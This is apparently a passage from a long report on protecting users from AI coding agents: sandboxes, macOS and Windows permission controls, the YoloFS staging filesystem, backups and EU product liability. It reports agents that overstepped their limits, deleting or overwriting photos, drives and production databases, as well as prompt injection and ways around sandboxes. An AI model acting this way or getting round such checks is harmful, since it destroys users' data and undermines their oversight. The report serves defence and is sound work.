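In a session of 500 commands, Sandlock would add about 2.5 seconds in total, and Docker would add more than two minutes if it started a new container for every command. A user who keeps one container open for the whole session avoids most of Docker's delay after the first command.

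Wang and Zheng also tested longer work by running a database, Redis. It ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, apart from normal variation, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Rules about particular internet hosts caused more delay, because a supervising program has to check each message. They raised the time for a small message and its reply from 20 to 55 millionths of a second. A user would not notice this, since a single request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

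Sandlock's makers measured these figures themselves, on one modest computer. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock. Wang and Zheng also ran ten simple checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and the sandbox passed them all. The checks confirm that the basic rules work, but they did not test the sandbox against a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for a computer shared by customers who may be hostile to each other.

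The delay is tiny compared with the time an approval prompt takes. Anthropic says that its sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, and Cursor says that its agents stop 40% less often in a sandbox.

Both numbers come from the companies that sell the products, and neither company describes its method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the count. The figures are also not directly comparable, because an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but neither figure measures how much damage the sandbox prevented. There seems to be no public study comparing losses among similar users with and without a sandbox.

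### Sandboxes that are on by default

Codex has its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands in the default mode can write to the project but cannot use the network. Claude Cowork runs its commands in the virtual machine by design, so users do not have to set anything up.

Other coding agents leave more to the user. Anthropic introduced the sandbox in Claude Code as an option that users turn on. In February 2026, when Cursor's sandbox was a few months old, a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in it. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale* reports that the local sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app is in public preview and users can turn it on or off for each session.

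A sandbox may not be running even when its setting is on. GitLab offers a sandbox for agents that work on its build machines. If a machine lacks the necessary permissions, the job continues without protection, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. Copilot's sandbox already blocks a command if the computer cannot apply the sandbox's rules. Blocking the command is safer for home users too, since few of them read logs.

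### Why users turn them off

Many ordinary commands, even basic tests, need more access than their names suggest. In Cursor's early tests, the agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access, because the error message did not explain the cause. After Cursor changed the message to name the restriction, agents recovered much better.

A user who meets such an error can remove every limit at once. In Codex, the setting for this is called `danger-full-access`, and OpenAI's *Permissions* advises people to use it only when they intend such broad access. OpenAI's "full access" combination also turns off approval prompts, which leaves the model's training as the main protection. According to OpenAI, most of the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions in July happened with full access on.

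A narrower exception is usually enough. If a job fails because it has to write to a second folder, the user can permit that folder and leave the other restrictions in place. A developer can often work out which folder caused the failure, but an office worker probably can't, so the harness should name the folder and offer to permit only that one.

Letting individual commands run outside the sandbox also creates a weakness. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that planted text or a tired user's click can lead this process to run a command unsandboxed. NVIDIA therefore advises that users approve each exception separately, with no option to allow all later ones. A company can also remove the choice, as OpenAI does by requiring its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox.

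A sandbox is also software, and researchers have found flaws in several of them, which the makers have repaired.

### Files inside the boundary

No sandbox can fully protect the files that an agent has to change, because the kernel has no record of what the user wanted. A sandbox that limited the agent to the Photos folder would still allow the `mv` command that overwrote the first card's pictures. OpenAI's example of a photo job lets commands modify the Pictures folder and blocks the network, which stops commands from uploading the pictures but not from deleting or overwriting them.

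Nick Davidov's family photos were probably in the folder he had shared with Claude Cowork. If so, the agent could have deleted them even with the virtual machine working perfectly.

Finer permissions reduce this risk. Cowork can make a folder read-only, readable and writable, or writable without deletion. The third option would suit many tidying jobs, although a rule against deletion does not by itself stop a program from overwriting a picture. Strands Box adds rules that depend on what the agent has already done. For example, it can block web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data. But these rules do not cover files the user has given the agent direct access to. Marc Brooker of AWS also warns that the additional code creates more opportunities for bugs that could let an agent bypass the rules.

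For the photo job, the user could make the two card folders read-only and give the agent an empty folder for the sorted copies. The kernel would then block any command that would change or delete an original. She would need enough disk space for a second set of pictures, and the agent could still lose some copies by giving two of them the same name. But the originals would still be there, and she could compare the number of pictures in both places before deleting anything herself.

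## Permissions in macOS and Windows

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code protect only people who use those products. Apple and Microsoft can limit every program on a computer, including an agent whose maker offers no sandbox, because programs have to go through the operating system to open a file or control another app. Ordinary file permissions don't help much because an agent inherits its user's rights. Both companies therefore also attach permissions to the program itself or give the agent its own account.

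### How macOS decides what an app can open

Since version 10.15, macOS has required apps to get the user's consent before opening files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network drives, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) adds removable drives and Time Machine backups to the list. If an agent's Mac app has permission only for Downloads and tries to read a tax return in Documents, macOS asks the user for consent. If she refuses, the app can't open the file, whatever the model or the harness does next. The app can't give itself permission, because only the user can change that in the Privacy & Security settings.

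Full Disk Access gives an app access to all the protected locations at once, along with mail, messages and browsing history. It does not override ordinary file permissions, so an app run by one user of a shared Mac still cannot open another user's private files. The Eclectic Light Company says Full Disk Access is usually the simplest fix when an app has trouble with protected folders. Many apps therefore keep access they don't need, and the blog advises users to check from time to time which apps have it.

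Developers have also found it easy to get users to grant the permission. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that when an app without Full Disk Access tries to read a protected file, macOS blocks and records the attempt. The app can then appear in the Full Disk Access list with its switch off, so the developer only has to direct the user there to turn it on.

An agent that runs in a terminal window is harder to limit this way. As The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains, a command-line tool's access on macOS depends on the permissions of the app that started it, usually Terminal. If a user once gave Terminal Full Disk Access for a backup command, a coding agent she starts there today has it too. She can revoke Terminal's access, but then her own commands lose it as well.

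macOS 27, also known as Golden Gate, closed some gaps before the autumn's dispute over AI agents led to larger changes. It moved the database that stores the user's privacy choices, so an app with Full Disk Access can no longer rewrite them, according to a comment quoted by Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. The same comment describes new protection for the data folders of certain apps, including Firefox, whose profile folder had become inaccessible from Terminal.

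macOS 27 also denies an app access to data belonging to other developers' apps unless the user changes this in the settings, instead of showing a prompt as it did before. Crosley warns in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* that a program can mistake the refusal for a missing file. An agent might then try to recreate a file that is still there, much as Cursor's agents repeated blocked commands when the error did not give the cause.

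### The new controls in macOS 27.3

On 2 October 2026, after the dispute over Meta's Muse, Apple warned developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that put users at risk. It said the danger would grow as agents became more capable, and promised that granting the permission would require "very explicit" action, as Engadget reports. In mid-November it added new controls to the second beta of macOS 27.3.

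| | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 beta |
|---|---|---|
| Control of other apps | One setting, Device Control and Data Access, covers them all | System & App Protection Override, which the user can limit to named apps |
| Assistive technology, such as tools for people who cannot use a mouse | Uses the same setting | Has its own setting, Accessibility |
| Full Disk Access | All protected folders or none | All protected folders, or only those the user chooses |
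| Duration | Until the user removes the permission | The user can make the app ask each time |
| While one app controls another | No dedicated indicator | An indicator in the menu bar |

The old control setting let an app send email, edit photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and operate any other app. A user who wanted an agent to sort her mail had to allow all of this. Under the new setting, she could let it control Mail but not Messages, an example from *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). She can still let an app bypass the protections altogether. Such an app can control the whole Mac, reach all its data and record every keystroke, according to Apple's support document, quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026).

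Folder-by-folder access could make Full Disk Access less of an all-or-nothing choice, but in early November it was still unclear whether an app could get access to the Messages database alone. The change also helps only if the app works with less than full access. Apple told developers to prepare for this, but a developer could still design an app that refuses to start until the user grants access to the whole disk.

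The new warning is much plainer than a switch in a list. According to Engadget, it reads "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from", followed by the app's name. The user then has to review what the app could do, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all her data, and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos. An office worker can understand this without knowing any commands. But the warning only describes the most an app could do, so the user can't tell from it what an agent will later do with the permission.

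Most Mac users did not yet have these controls at the start of December because macOS 27.3 was still in beta. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) dates the third public beta to 1 December, and TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* lists the final release as expected later that month. Details are still changing. Viticci mentions a Terminal command that apparently hid the menu bar indicator in the second beta, and TecnoAndroid reports that the third removed some of the hidden switches for turning off the new protections. Removing them is sensible because an agent with shell access might have been able to turn off the protections itself.

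### Old permissions, harmless utilities and Siri

The new rules apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it. The people who granted it most freely get no extra protection until they review their settings. Withdrawing all old permissions could stop people's backups without their noticing, so Apple's choice to leave them alone is understandable. Viticci reports that the menu bar will show a persistent list of apps with Full Disk Access, which should at least make forgotten permissions easier to find.

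Developers of small utilities complain that programs for arranging windows or adding keyboard shortcuts trigger the same warnings as an AI agent, because they also need to control other apps. In the German article *macOS 27.3*, the developer Wojciech Kulik counts nine clicks to grant this permission, with a large red warning symbol and several risks to confirm one by one. He also objects that Apple shows the same warnings for programs from the App Store, although technical restrictions greatly limit their control over other apps.

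Kulik argues that the warnings confuse what the permission grants with what someone might do by misusing it. They mention personal files and banking sites, for example, but the permission does not directly open protected files or capture text typed into protected password fields. Apple's broader wording is still defensible for an agent, because an app that can operate Mail can open and read a message without accessing the mail files. The wording is much less informative for a tool that only moves windows.

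*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testers also complained that they could not dismiss the indicator. Apple has made exceptions for backup programs and assistive technology, whose developers can apply to keep the old behaviour for new installations. It is unclear whether window managers qualify. If people see the same red symbol for a window manager and for an agent that can delete their mail, they are likely to develop approval fatigue. Kulik would prefer smaller permissions that match what each program does, which would probably protect users better than a longer warning. Apple's option to name individual apps is a step in that direction.

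Apple also has a commercial interest in these rules because it makes its own agent. Viticci has some sympathy for the argument that frightening users away from rival agents is convenient for Apple, since Siri AI has comparable access but does not go through the same permission process or appear in the Full Disk Access list. According to TecnoAndroid, the update that adds the warnings also lets Siri perform more complex actions in Messages and Photos and manage files and folders directly.

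This does not make the warnings false, and Apple has not removed Full Disk Access. Viticci thinks the new controls could help Apple's competitors, because people who do not trust Meta or OpenAI with their whole disk might trust them with one folder. But the risk of a mistaken deletion does not depend on who made the agent. Apple would have a stronger case if Siri appeared in the same list, with the same choice of folders.

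### Separate accounts for agents in Windows

Microsoft has focused more on separating the agent from the user. In late 2025 it began testing an "agent workspace" in Windows 11, a separate desktop where an agent could work in the background under its own account. The agent needed the user's consent to use personal folders such as Documents, Desktop and Pictures, and the user could choose to always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it.

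When an agent has its own account, Windows can use ordinary file permissions to block it from files that the user can open. The activity log can also record whether the agent or the user deleted something.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) describes session isolation, a similar arrangement for developers. The agent gets its own account and session, so it does not share the user's desktop, clipboard or input devices. This prevents it from, for example, typing into a window the user has open or reading a password she has just copied. The first version was for agents that work without a visible desktop, and more versions were to follow.

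### Microsoft Execution Containers

Session isolation is one part of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which Microsoft announced as an early preview in June. A developer lists the files and internet addresses that an agent needs, and Windows blocks the rest. For quick jobs, such as running a script the model has just written, MXC can instead use process isolation, which confines the script within the user's own session. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot was already using process isolation in June.

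MXC is meant to save developers from building their own Windows sandboxes the way OpenAI did for Codex. David Wiesen of OpenAI said in Microsoft's announcement that the two companies were exploring how to combine Codex with MXC.

Microsoft's October post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent can change the website's files and read the live server's settings, but it cannot change those settings, even if the model selects that as the quickest way to finish. The agent cannot add permissions to the policy because the policy is outside its control.

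Unlike Apple's privacy settings, MXC does not cover every app automatically. If a developer does not use it, the agent normally runs with all the user's rights. Organisations can require it on the computers they manage, but someone who installs an agent at home mostly depends on the developer to use it.

### A policy for one folder and one site

Suppose Ana wants an agent to sort her holiday pictures by the place where she took them. The agent reads the coordinates stored in each picture and looks up the place name on a map site. Developers can write MXC policies in JSON, a common text format for settings, according to InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents*. This simplified policy uses invented field names:

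```
{
  "files":   { "read_and_write": ["C:/Users/Ana/Pictures/Holiday"] },
  "network": { "allow": ["maps.example"] }
}
```

A real policy would also have to let the agent read the programs it uses. If the container held the whole agent, not only its commands, the policy would also have to allow the address of the model's servers. The table shows what should happen when a command tries various actions under Ana's policy.

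| Attempted action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move a picture within Holiday | Allowed | The folder is listed |
| Read the tax return in Documents | Blocked | Documents is not listed |
| Look up a place on maps.example | Allowed | The site is listed |
| Send a picture to another site | Blocked | That site is not listed |
| Send a picture to maps.example | Allowed, if the site accepts it | The policy names the site, not what the agent may send |
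| Delete every picture in Holiday | Allowed | Deleting is a way of changing the folder |

The two blocked actions would stay blocked even if planted text had misled the model or Ana had approved the command without reading it. In the last two rows, the policy is too coarse to help her.

Her protection also depends on how well MXC enforces the policy. After the June preview, InfoQ reported that Microsoft had warned developers in its documentation not to treat MXC profiles as security boundaries yet, and that filtering of outgoing network traffic did not work. In that version, an attempt to send the picture to another site might have succeeded. Microsoft declared MXC generally available in October, and Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* now lists network access among the things MXC can filter. A developer who relies on the network rule should still test it by trying to reach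 a site not on the list.

Several of the other features are unfinished, as the table shows.

| Protection | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consent for protected folders on the Mac | Released |
| Closed app data and the protected privacy database in macOS 27 | Released |
| Access by folder or app, asking each time, and the new warnings in macOS 27.3 | Public beta |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available since October |
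| Labels from Microsoft's identity service, Entra, that distinguish an agent's actions from the user's | Promised in October for "soon" |
| Central control of agents on company computers through Microsoft's Agent 365 | Promised in October for "soon" |
| Small virtual machines for riskier jobs | On Microsoft's list of plans in June |

### Mistakes by an app that has permission

Apple's new rules would probably not have saved Nick Davidov's family photos, because consent cannot prevent an agent from making a mistake in a folder the user has let it access. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* points out that prompt injection also remains possible. An agent that may use Mail but not Messages can still obey a malicious email and delete other emails.

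Asking for permission at each use helps only if the user can tell what the agent is about to do. A prompt such as "Allow access to Pictures?" is the same whether the agent will count the pictures or erase them.

Separate permissions for reading and changing files would be more useful. Microsoft's website example already separates the two, and a developer could use this separation to protect Ana's original pictures. Apple's new choice covers which folders an app can reach, but reports on the beta don't mention a separate switch for changing or deleting the files in them.

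## Staging, undo and backups

Permissions and sandboxes give little protection to a file that an agent has to change, because an agent that can edit a picture can also ruin it. A system can protect such files by making the agent's changes reversible instead of forbidding them. If the agent then empties the wrong folder, the user can quickly restore her photo collection, and she doesn't have to approve every command.

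### Which actions can be undone

Reversing a change requires a copy of what was there before, but a copy does not help once a secret has been disclosed. As Zhong and colleagues put it, once an agent has read a secret, "it cannot unread it", and the text may already have gone to the model's servers or to a stranger.

| Effect | Can it be reversed? | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| A file edited, overwritten or deleted | Yes, if an earlier copy survives | Keep the copy, let the agent work |
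| A password or key read and sent | No, though the user can replace it | Block the reading or ask first |
| A private document sent | No, and there is nothing to replace | Block the reading or sending, or ask first |
| An email delivered | No | Hold it as a draft until the user approves |
| Online storage deleted | Depends on the provider | Delay the deletion, keep a separate copy |

The last row varies because reversibility depends on the system as well as the action. At Railway, the cloud provider in the PocketOS case, a customer who deleted storage through the website could cancel the deletion within 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted storage immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. An agent can still order a deletion, but Railway's system now schedules it instead of carrying it out immediately, as Abdelwahab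 describes on the company's blog.

Restoring data does not undo everything that happened while it was missing, such as the outage at PocketOS. But a copy can repair most damage to personal files, so a system that keeps copies can limit its questions to actions that would disclose information.

### How YoloFS holds changes apart

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS on this division and presented it in September 2026 at SOSP, an operating systems conference. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that organises stored data into files and folders. YoloFS sits on top of the normal filesystem, and every command the agent runs has to go through it. The agent's programs appear to be working on the real disk, but YoloFS sends their changes elsewhere.

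YoloFS keeps three things:

- **A store** holds the contents of every file that the agent has created or changed.
- **A map** records where to find each file the agent has affected. A path can lead to the store, to a place on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent has deleted the file.
- **A journal** lists each change to the map in order.

When the agent opens a real file to edit it, YoloFS copies the file into the store and the agent edits the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty and leaves the real file alone. Renaming only changes the map, so a huge video moves as quickly as a small file.

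The paper works through six operations on a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| Operation | Agent's view afterwards | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty `a/x` | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` | `a/x`, `a/y`, `a/z`, all unchanged |
| 2. Write new text in `a/x` | `a/x` (new text), `a/y`, `a/z` | The same |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/x` (new text), `a/z` | The same |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` (new text), `a/z` | The same |
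| 5. Create a folder `c` | `a/y` (new text), `a/z`, empty `c` | The same |
| 6. Move `a` into `c` and call it `b` | `c/b/y` (new text), `c/b/z` | The same |

The journal has five entries, because the second operation writes to a file already in the store and does not alter the map. When the user reviews the changes, YoloFS replays the journal, compares the result with the real disk and shows her the net effect: `a` became `c/b`, `x` was deleted and `y` was modified.

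If she accepts, YoloFS applies those changes to the real disk, and the old contents of `x` and `y` are gone. If she rejects them, it discards the store and the journal, and her three files stay as they were. She can also leave the changes staged and decide later. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

The same method would expose the overwritten holiday pictures. After the two `mv` commands, `2023/IMG_0412.jpg` would be the second card's picture, and the first card's picture would no longer have a path. Based on the paper's description, the review should therefore list the first card's picture as deleted.

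Staging also delays the harm that an agent's changes can do through other programs. If an agent put malicious code into a project's copy of Prettier, the user's editor would keep running the unaltered copy until she accepted the change.

### Snapshots after each command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and gives the agent a summary of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another method. A single list of changes at the end of a long session would not help the agent correct itself along the way.

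A snapshot is a marker in the journal. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the map by replaying the entries that led up to it, then switches to that map. The old contents are still in the store because YoloFS makes a new copy whenever the agent edits a file staged before the latest snapshot. These copies use disk space but do not slow down ordinary work, since YoloFS reads only the current map.

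When an agent's work is rolled back, YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps in its journal, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* explains that an ordinary rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including the evidence of what went wrong.

### Questions about sensitive files

Because staging cannot undo a disclosure, YoloFS checks each file access against the user's rules. A rule gives a file or folder one of five settings: allow everything, allow reading only, allow reading but ask before changes, ask before any access, or refuse access. The most specific rule applies, so a user could make `Photos` read-only and still let the agent write in `Photos/2023`.

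Suppose an agent builds a program from downloaded parts, and one part contains a hidden script that tries to read the user's SSH login key. A command filter would probably allow the build command because it looks routine. But by default, YoloFS asks the user before a program opens anything in the home folder outside the project, so it pauses the script and asks whether the script may read the key. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can save the answer as a rule for later sessions, but the agent cannot make or change rules.

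Permission rules also work better when they apply to files rather than commands. If a user accepts Codex's offer to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, Codex can then use it on any file without asking. A YoloFS rule covers one file or folder, whichever program opens it.

By default, commands can read everything inside the project without the user's approval, so a password kept there is exposed unless the user adds a rule for it. YoloFS also does not control the network, so it cannot stop an agent from sending out data it was allowed to read, and it could not have reversed the deletion of PocketOS's online storage.

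### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. In three tasks, the agent could read the harmful script directly. In five, it had to follow one or more further scripts to find the harmful code, and in the other three, the harmful code was in a compiled program without readable source code. Nobody told the agents to look out for damage.

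Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Copilot had the same counts but asked in a different task. Gemini caused damage in nine tasks and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and it did not mention the hidden effect.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. When the code checker deleted two files, the agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. It also reversed the damage in two of the three tasks where it could not read the program. In the third, it accepted the program's changes to the project's settings as valid repairs.

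The agent also accepted the damage in two other tasks. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of publishing a program. Another replaced the user's settings with defaults during an installation. In all three cases the damage looked like something the task might require. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but no user reviewed them in the test. YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts all 11 tasks as "caught", but eight is the better measure of what the agent achieved.

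### Routine work and speed

The second test had 112 simple jobs, such as copying a file or searching a folder. Some used only files inside the project, while others involved files outside it or links to them. A script answered every permission question with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

| Set-up | Jobs completed | Questions per job | Tool calls per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
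| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions Claude Code asked, without reducing the number of jobs it completed. Codex asked questions as rarely as Claude Code did with YoloFS, but it often had to run a command twice, first in its sandbox and then outside it.

The count leaves out the final review. If each of these small jobs ended with one, the user would have to act about 1.4 times per job with YoloFS, more often than with plain Claude Code. A single review at the end of a session of several hundred commands would add much less, but nobody has measured how long that review would take.

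YoloFS caused very little delay. It read and wrote a large file at within about 2% of normal speed. In a longer test that involved building the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end, when YoloFS applied changes to more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, an older staging system that is part of Linux, took 18% longer than YoloFS to do the same work. BranchFS, a research system by Wang and Zheng (2026), who also made Sandlock, added more than two minutes to a 20-second build, though its main purpose is to let several agents try different solutions side by side.

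All these results come from YoloFS's developers. The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, a size the developers chose to make unexpected changes easy to spot, and each task had a three-minute limit. An agent might easily miss two deleted files among the thousands that a large build creates. The developers tested YoloFS with one agent and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, so most home users cannot install it.

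### Git, disk snapshots and built-in checkpoints

People who can't use YoloFS have several older ways to get files back.

| Method | What it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Any version the user has saved in it | Unsaved work, files it does not track, everything if the agent deletes its history |
| Snapshots of a whole disk or folder, as in ZFS and Btrfs | All files in the selected area, however they changed | Changes since the last snapshot; the user's own later work, if she restores everything |
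| Checkpoints in the agent's harness | Files changed with the built-in editing tools | Usually, files changed by shell commands |
| A backup that the agent cannot reach | Everything in the last copy | Work done since then |

Git is better suited to code than to family photos. Users often set it to ignore large files and files containing passwords, so it keeps no earlier versions of them. Agents also sometimes run Git commands that discard uncommitted work.

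The ZFS and Btrfs filesystems can save the state of a disk or folder at a chosen moment. They capture the effects of every command but do not separate the agent's changes from the user's. If the user wrote a letter while the agent was working, restoring the whole folder may remove the letter too. Someone also has to move existing files onto a disk formatted with ZFS or Btrfs first.

Checkpoints take the least effort because they come with the agent. Claude Code makes one each time the user sends a request, and keeps the 100 most recent in a session for about 30 days, according to Anthropic. The user can return the files to an earlier checkpoint from a menu. But Claude Code only tracks changes made with its own editing tools. If it overwrites holiday pictures with `mv`, there is no earlier version to restore, and if the agent did nothing else, the menu does not offer to restore files. Claude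 Code also usually doesn't track edits by helper agents it starts.

This gap covers most of the worst losses in earlier sections, since the agents deleted those home folders, drives and projects with shell commands or scripts. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* similarly warns that VS Code's checkpoints do not reverse terminal commands or changes to online services. VS Code also lets Copilot users keep or undo each edit, but unlike staged changes, these edits are already on the disk, so other programs can use them before anybody has reviewed them.

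Other products' undo features also have gaps. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI's checkpoints are off by default and stored on the computer where it runs. A command that erases the disk can therefore erase them too. Replit, a service for building apps online, doesn't restore the database in a rollback unless the user chooses to include it.

Undoing can destroy work as well. GitHub says that rewinding Copilot's command-line version restores only the files Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits alone. It skips files over 10 megabytes and records nothing for a request that changed more than 500 files. But on the same page, GitHub warns that a rewind reverts the entire workspace, including the user's own edits, and deletes any new files. Until GitHub resolves the contradiction, a careful user would copy recent work elsewhere before rewinding.

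### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it along with the original. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes learning this in February 2026, when he was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a website to Amazon's cloud. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of the ones it manages. That record was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and started to build a second one.

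Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record across. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, then had Terraform delete everything listed in it, which now meant the live system. This deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' coursework, along with all the automatic snapshots Grigorev could see. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake alone had only produced duplicates.

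Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He has since made backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup as a new database and checks that the database can be read. Grigorev accepts the blame. He says Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

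At home, the simplest equivalent is an external drive that the user connects only to make a backup, while no agent is running. An online backup also works if it keeps old versions and the agent cannot delete them. A service that only synchronises folders is less reliable because it also copies deletions. A single recent copy may not be enough, since a new backup may replace the good version with the damaged one before the user notices the harm.

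### Accepting changes unread

Staging moves the user's decision to the end of the job, when she may have several thousand changes to review. She wants the result, the agent has told her the work is finished, and one click accepts everything, so approval fatigue could occur here too. Microsoft documents a VS Code setting that accepts an agent's edits automatically after a delay. The setting belongs to a part of VS Code that Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027.

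The ability to undo may also make people less careful beforehand. The documentation for Cline, another coding agent, says checkpoints make automatic approval practical, and suggests letting the agent run and restoring the files if something goes wrong. This is sensible advice for edits the checkpoints cover, but risky for a user who believes they cover everything.

A final review still has advantages over prompts. It shows effects rather than commands, comes once rather than hundreds of times, and can wait until the user has time to read it. But the order of the list matters a lot. In the junction deletion of September 2026, a review that listed every path would have hidden the mistake, whereas "48,218 files deleted outside the test copy" at the top would have been hard to miss.

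Some users will accept changes without reading what they are accepting, however it is worded, so they should still be able to recover files afterward. A harness could keep deleted and overwritten originals for a month after the user accepts, much as iCloud does with deleted files. This would take up disk space, and users would need a way to erase private files immediately. The agent should not be able to use that option.

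## Legal duties and liability

Makers mostly decide whether an agent keeps copies of deleted files or runs in a sandbox. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives them a financial reason to choose the safer design. It makes them pay for some of the private data that a defective product destroys, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

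### Software as a product

The directive replaces a law from 1985. It treats software as a product whether the user installs it or uses it online, and even if it is free. A company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If one company's agent relies on another's model, as Cursor can with Claude, and a defect in the model causes the damage, the user can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

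Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. This may protect the volunteers behind a project like OpenClaw, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

The new rules cover only products first supplied on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor were available before then. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Under the directive, the change must be substantial, which normally means that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee it and that it creates or increases a danger. A new model that lets an agent work unattended for hours might qualify, while a small bug fix would not. Until courts settle this, users of the best-known agents cannot be sure which law protects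 them.

### A drive with family and client pictures

Suppose a photographer in Munich uses an agent that first went on sale in January 2027. She asks it to clear a cache, and it erases the drive that holds her photos, much as Antigravity erased Tassos M.'s drive in 2025. The table shows what she could claim under the directive if the agent was defective.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
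| Pictures of her children | Yes | She uses them only privately |
| Clients' wedding pictures, and fees she has to refund | No | The data served her profession |
| Family portraits that she also shows on her business website | No | Partly professional use is enough to exclude data |
| Family pictures that she can restore free from a backup | Usually not | She has suffered no financial loss |
| A laptop for work and private use, if the agent damages it | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |

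The third row depends on a recital, part of the directive's explanatory introduction. The article mentions only data "not used for professional purposes". According to the recital, the exclusion is meant to prevent too many lawsuits. The exclusion also leaves out many of the worst losses so far, such as PocketOS's database, because people use agents so much for work. The photographer may still have a claim for the wedding pictures under contract law or other national rules.

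She may receive little even for the family pictures. The directive covers the cost of recovering private data but lets each country decide how to calculate it. If a recovery firm charged €1,200 for the whole drive and a quarter of the pictures were private, a court that split the bill by number of pictures would award her €300. If nobody could recover the pictures, their market value would be close to zero, and she could claim for distress only if national law allowed it.

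A stolen password or a leaked letter does not by itself support a claim under the directive, but data protection law may provide one.

### Proving that the agent was defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account how people can be expected to use it. According to the recitals, this includes some careless use, such as mistakes a machine operator makes when their concentration lapses. Approving an unreadable command after fifty harmless ones seems similar, so the photographer's click would not necessarily defeat her claim. The maker also could not make an unsafe agent acceptable just by warning that it might delete files. But she could not win just by showing that a competitor's agent had a better sandbox.

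The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. Erasing a drive in response to a request to clear a cache looks like an obvious malfunction, but the maker could more easily dispute this if the request was to "clean up my drive".

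If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Germany goes further by also letting courts order third parties, including software suppliers, to disclose information, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This could help if the photographer sued the harness's maker but the model's supplier held the important records. However, a third party's refusal to disclose does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

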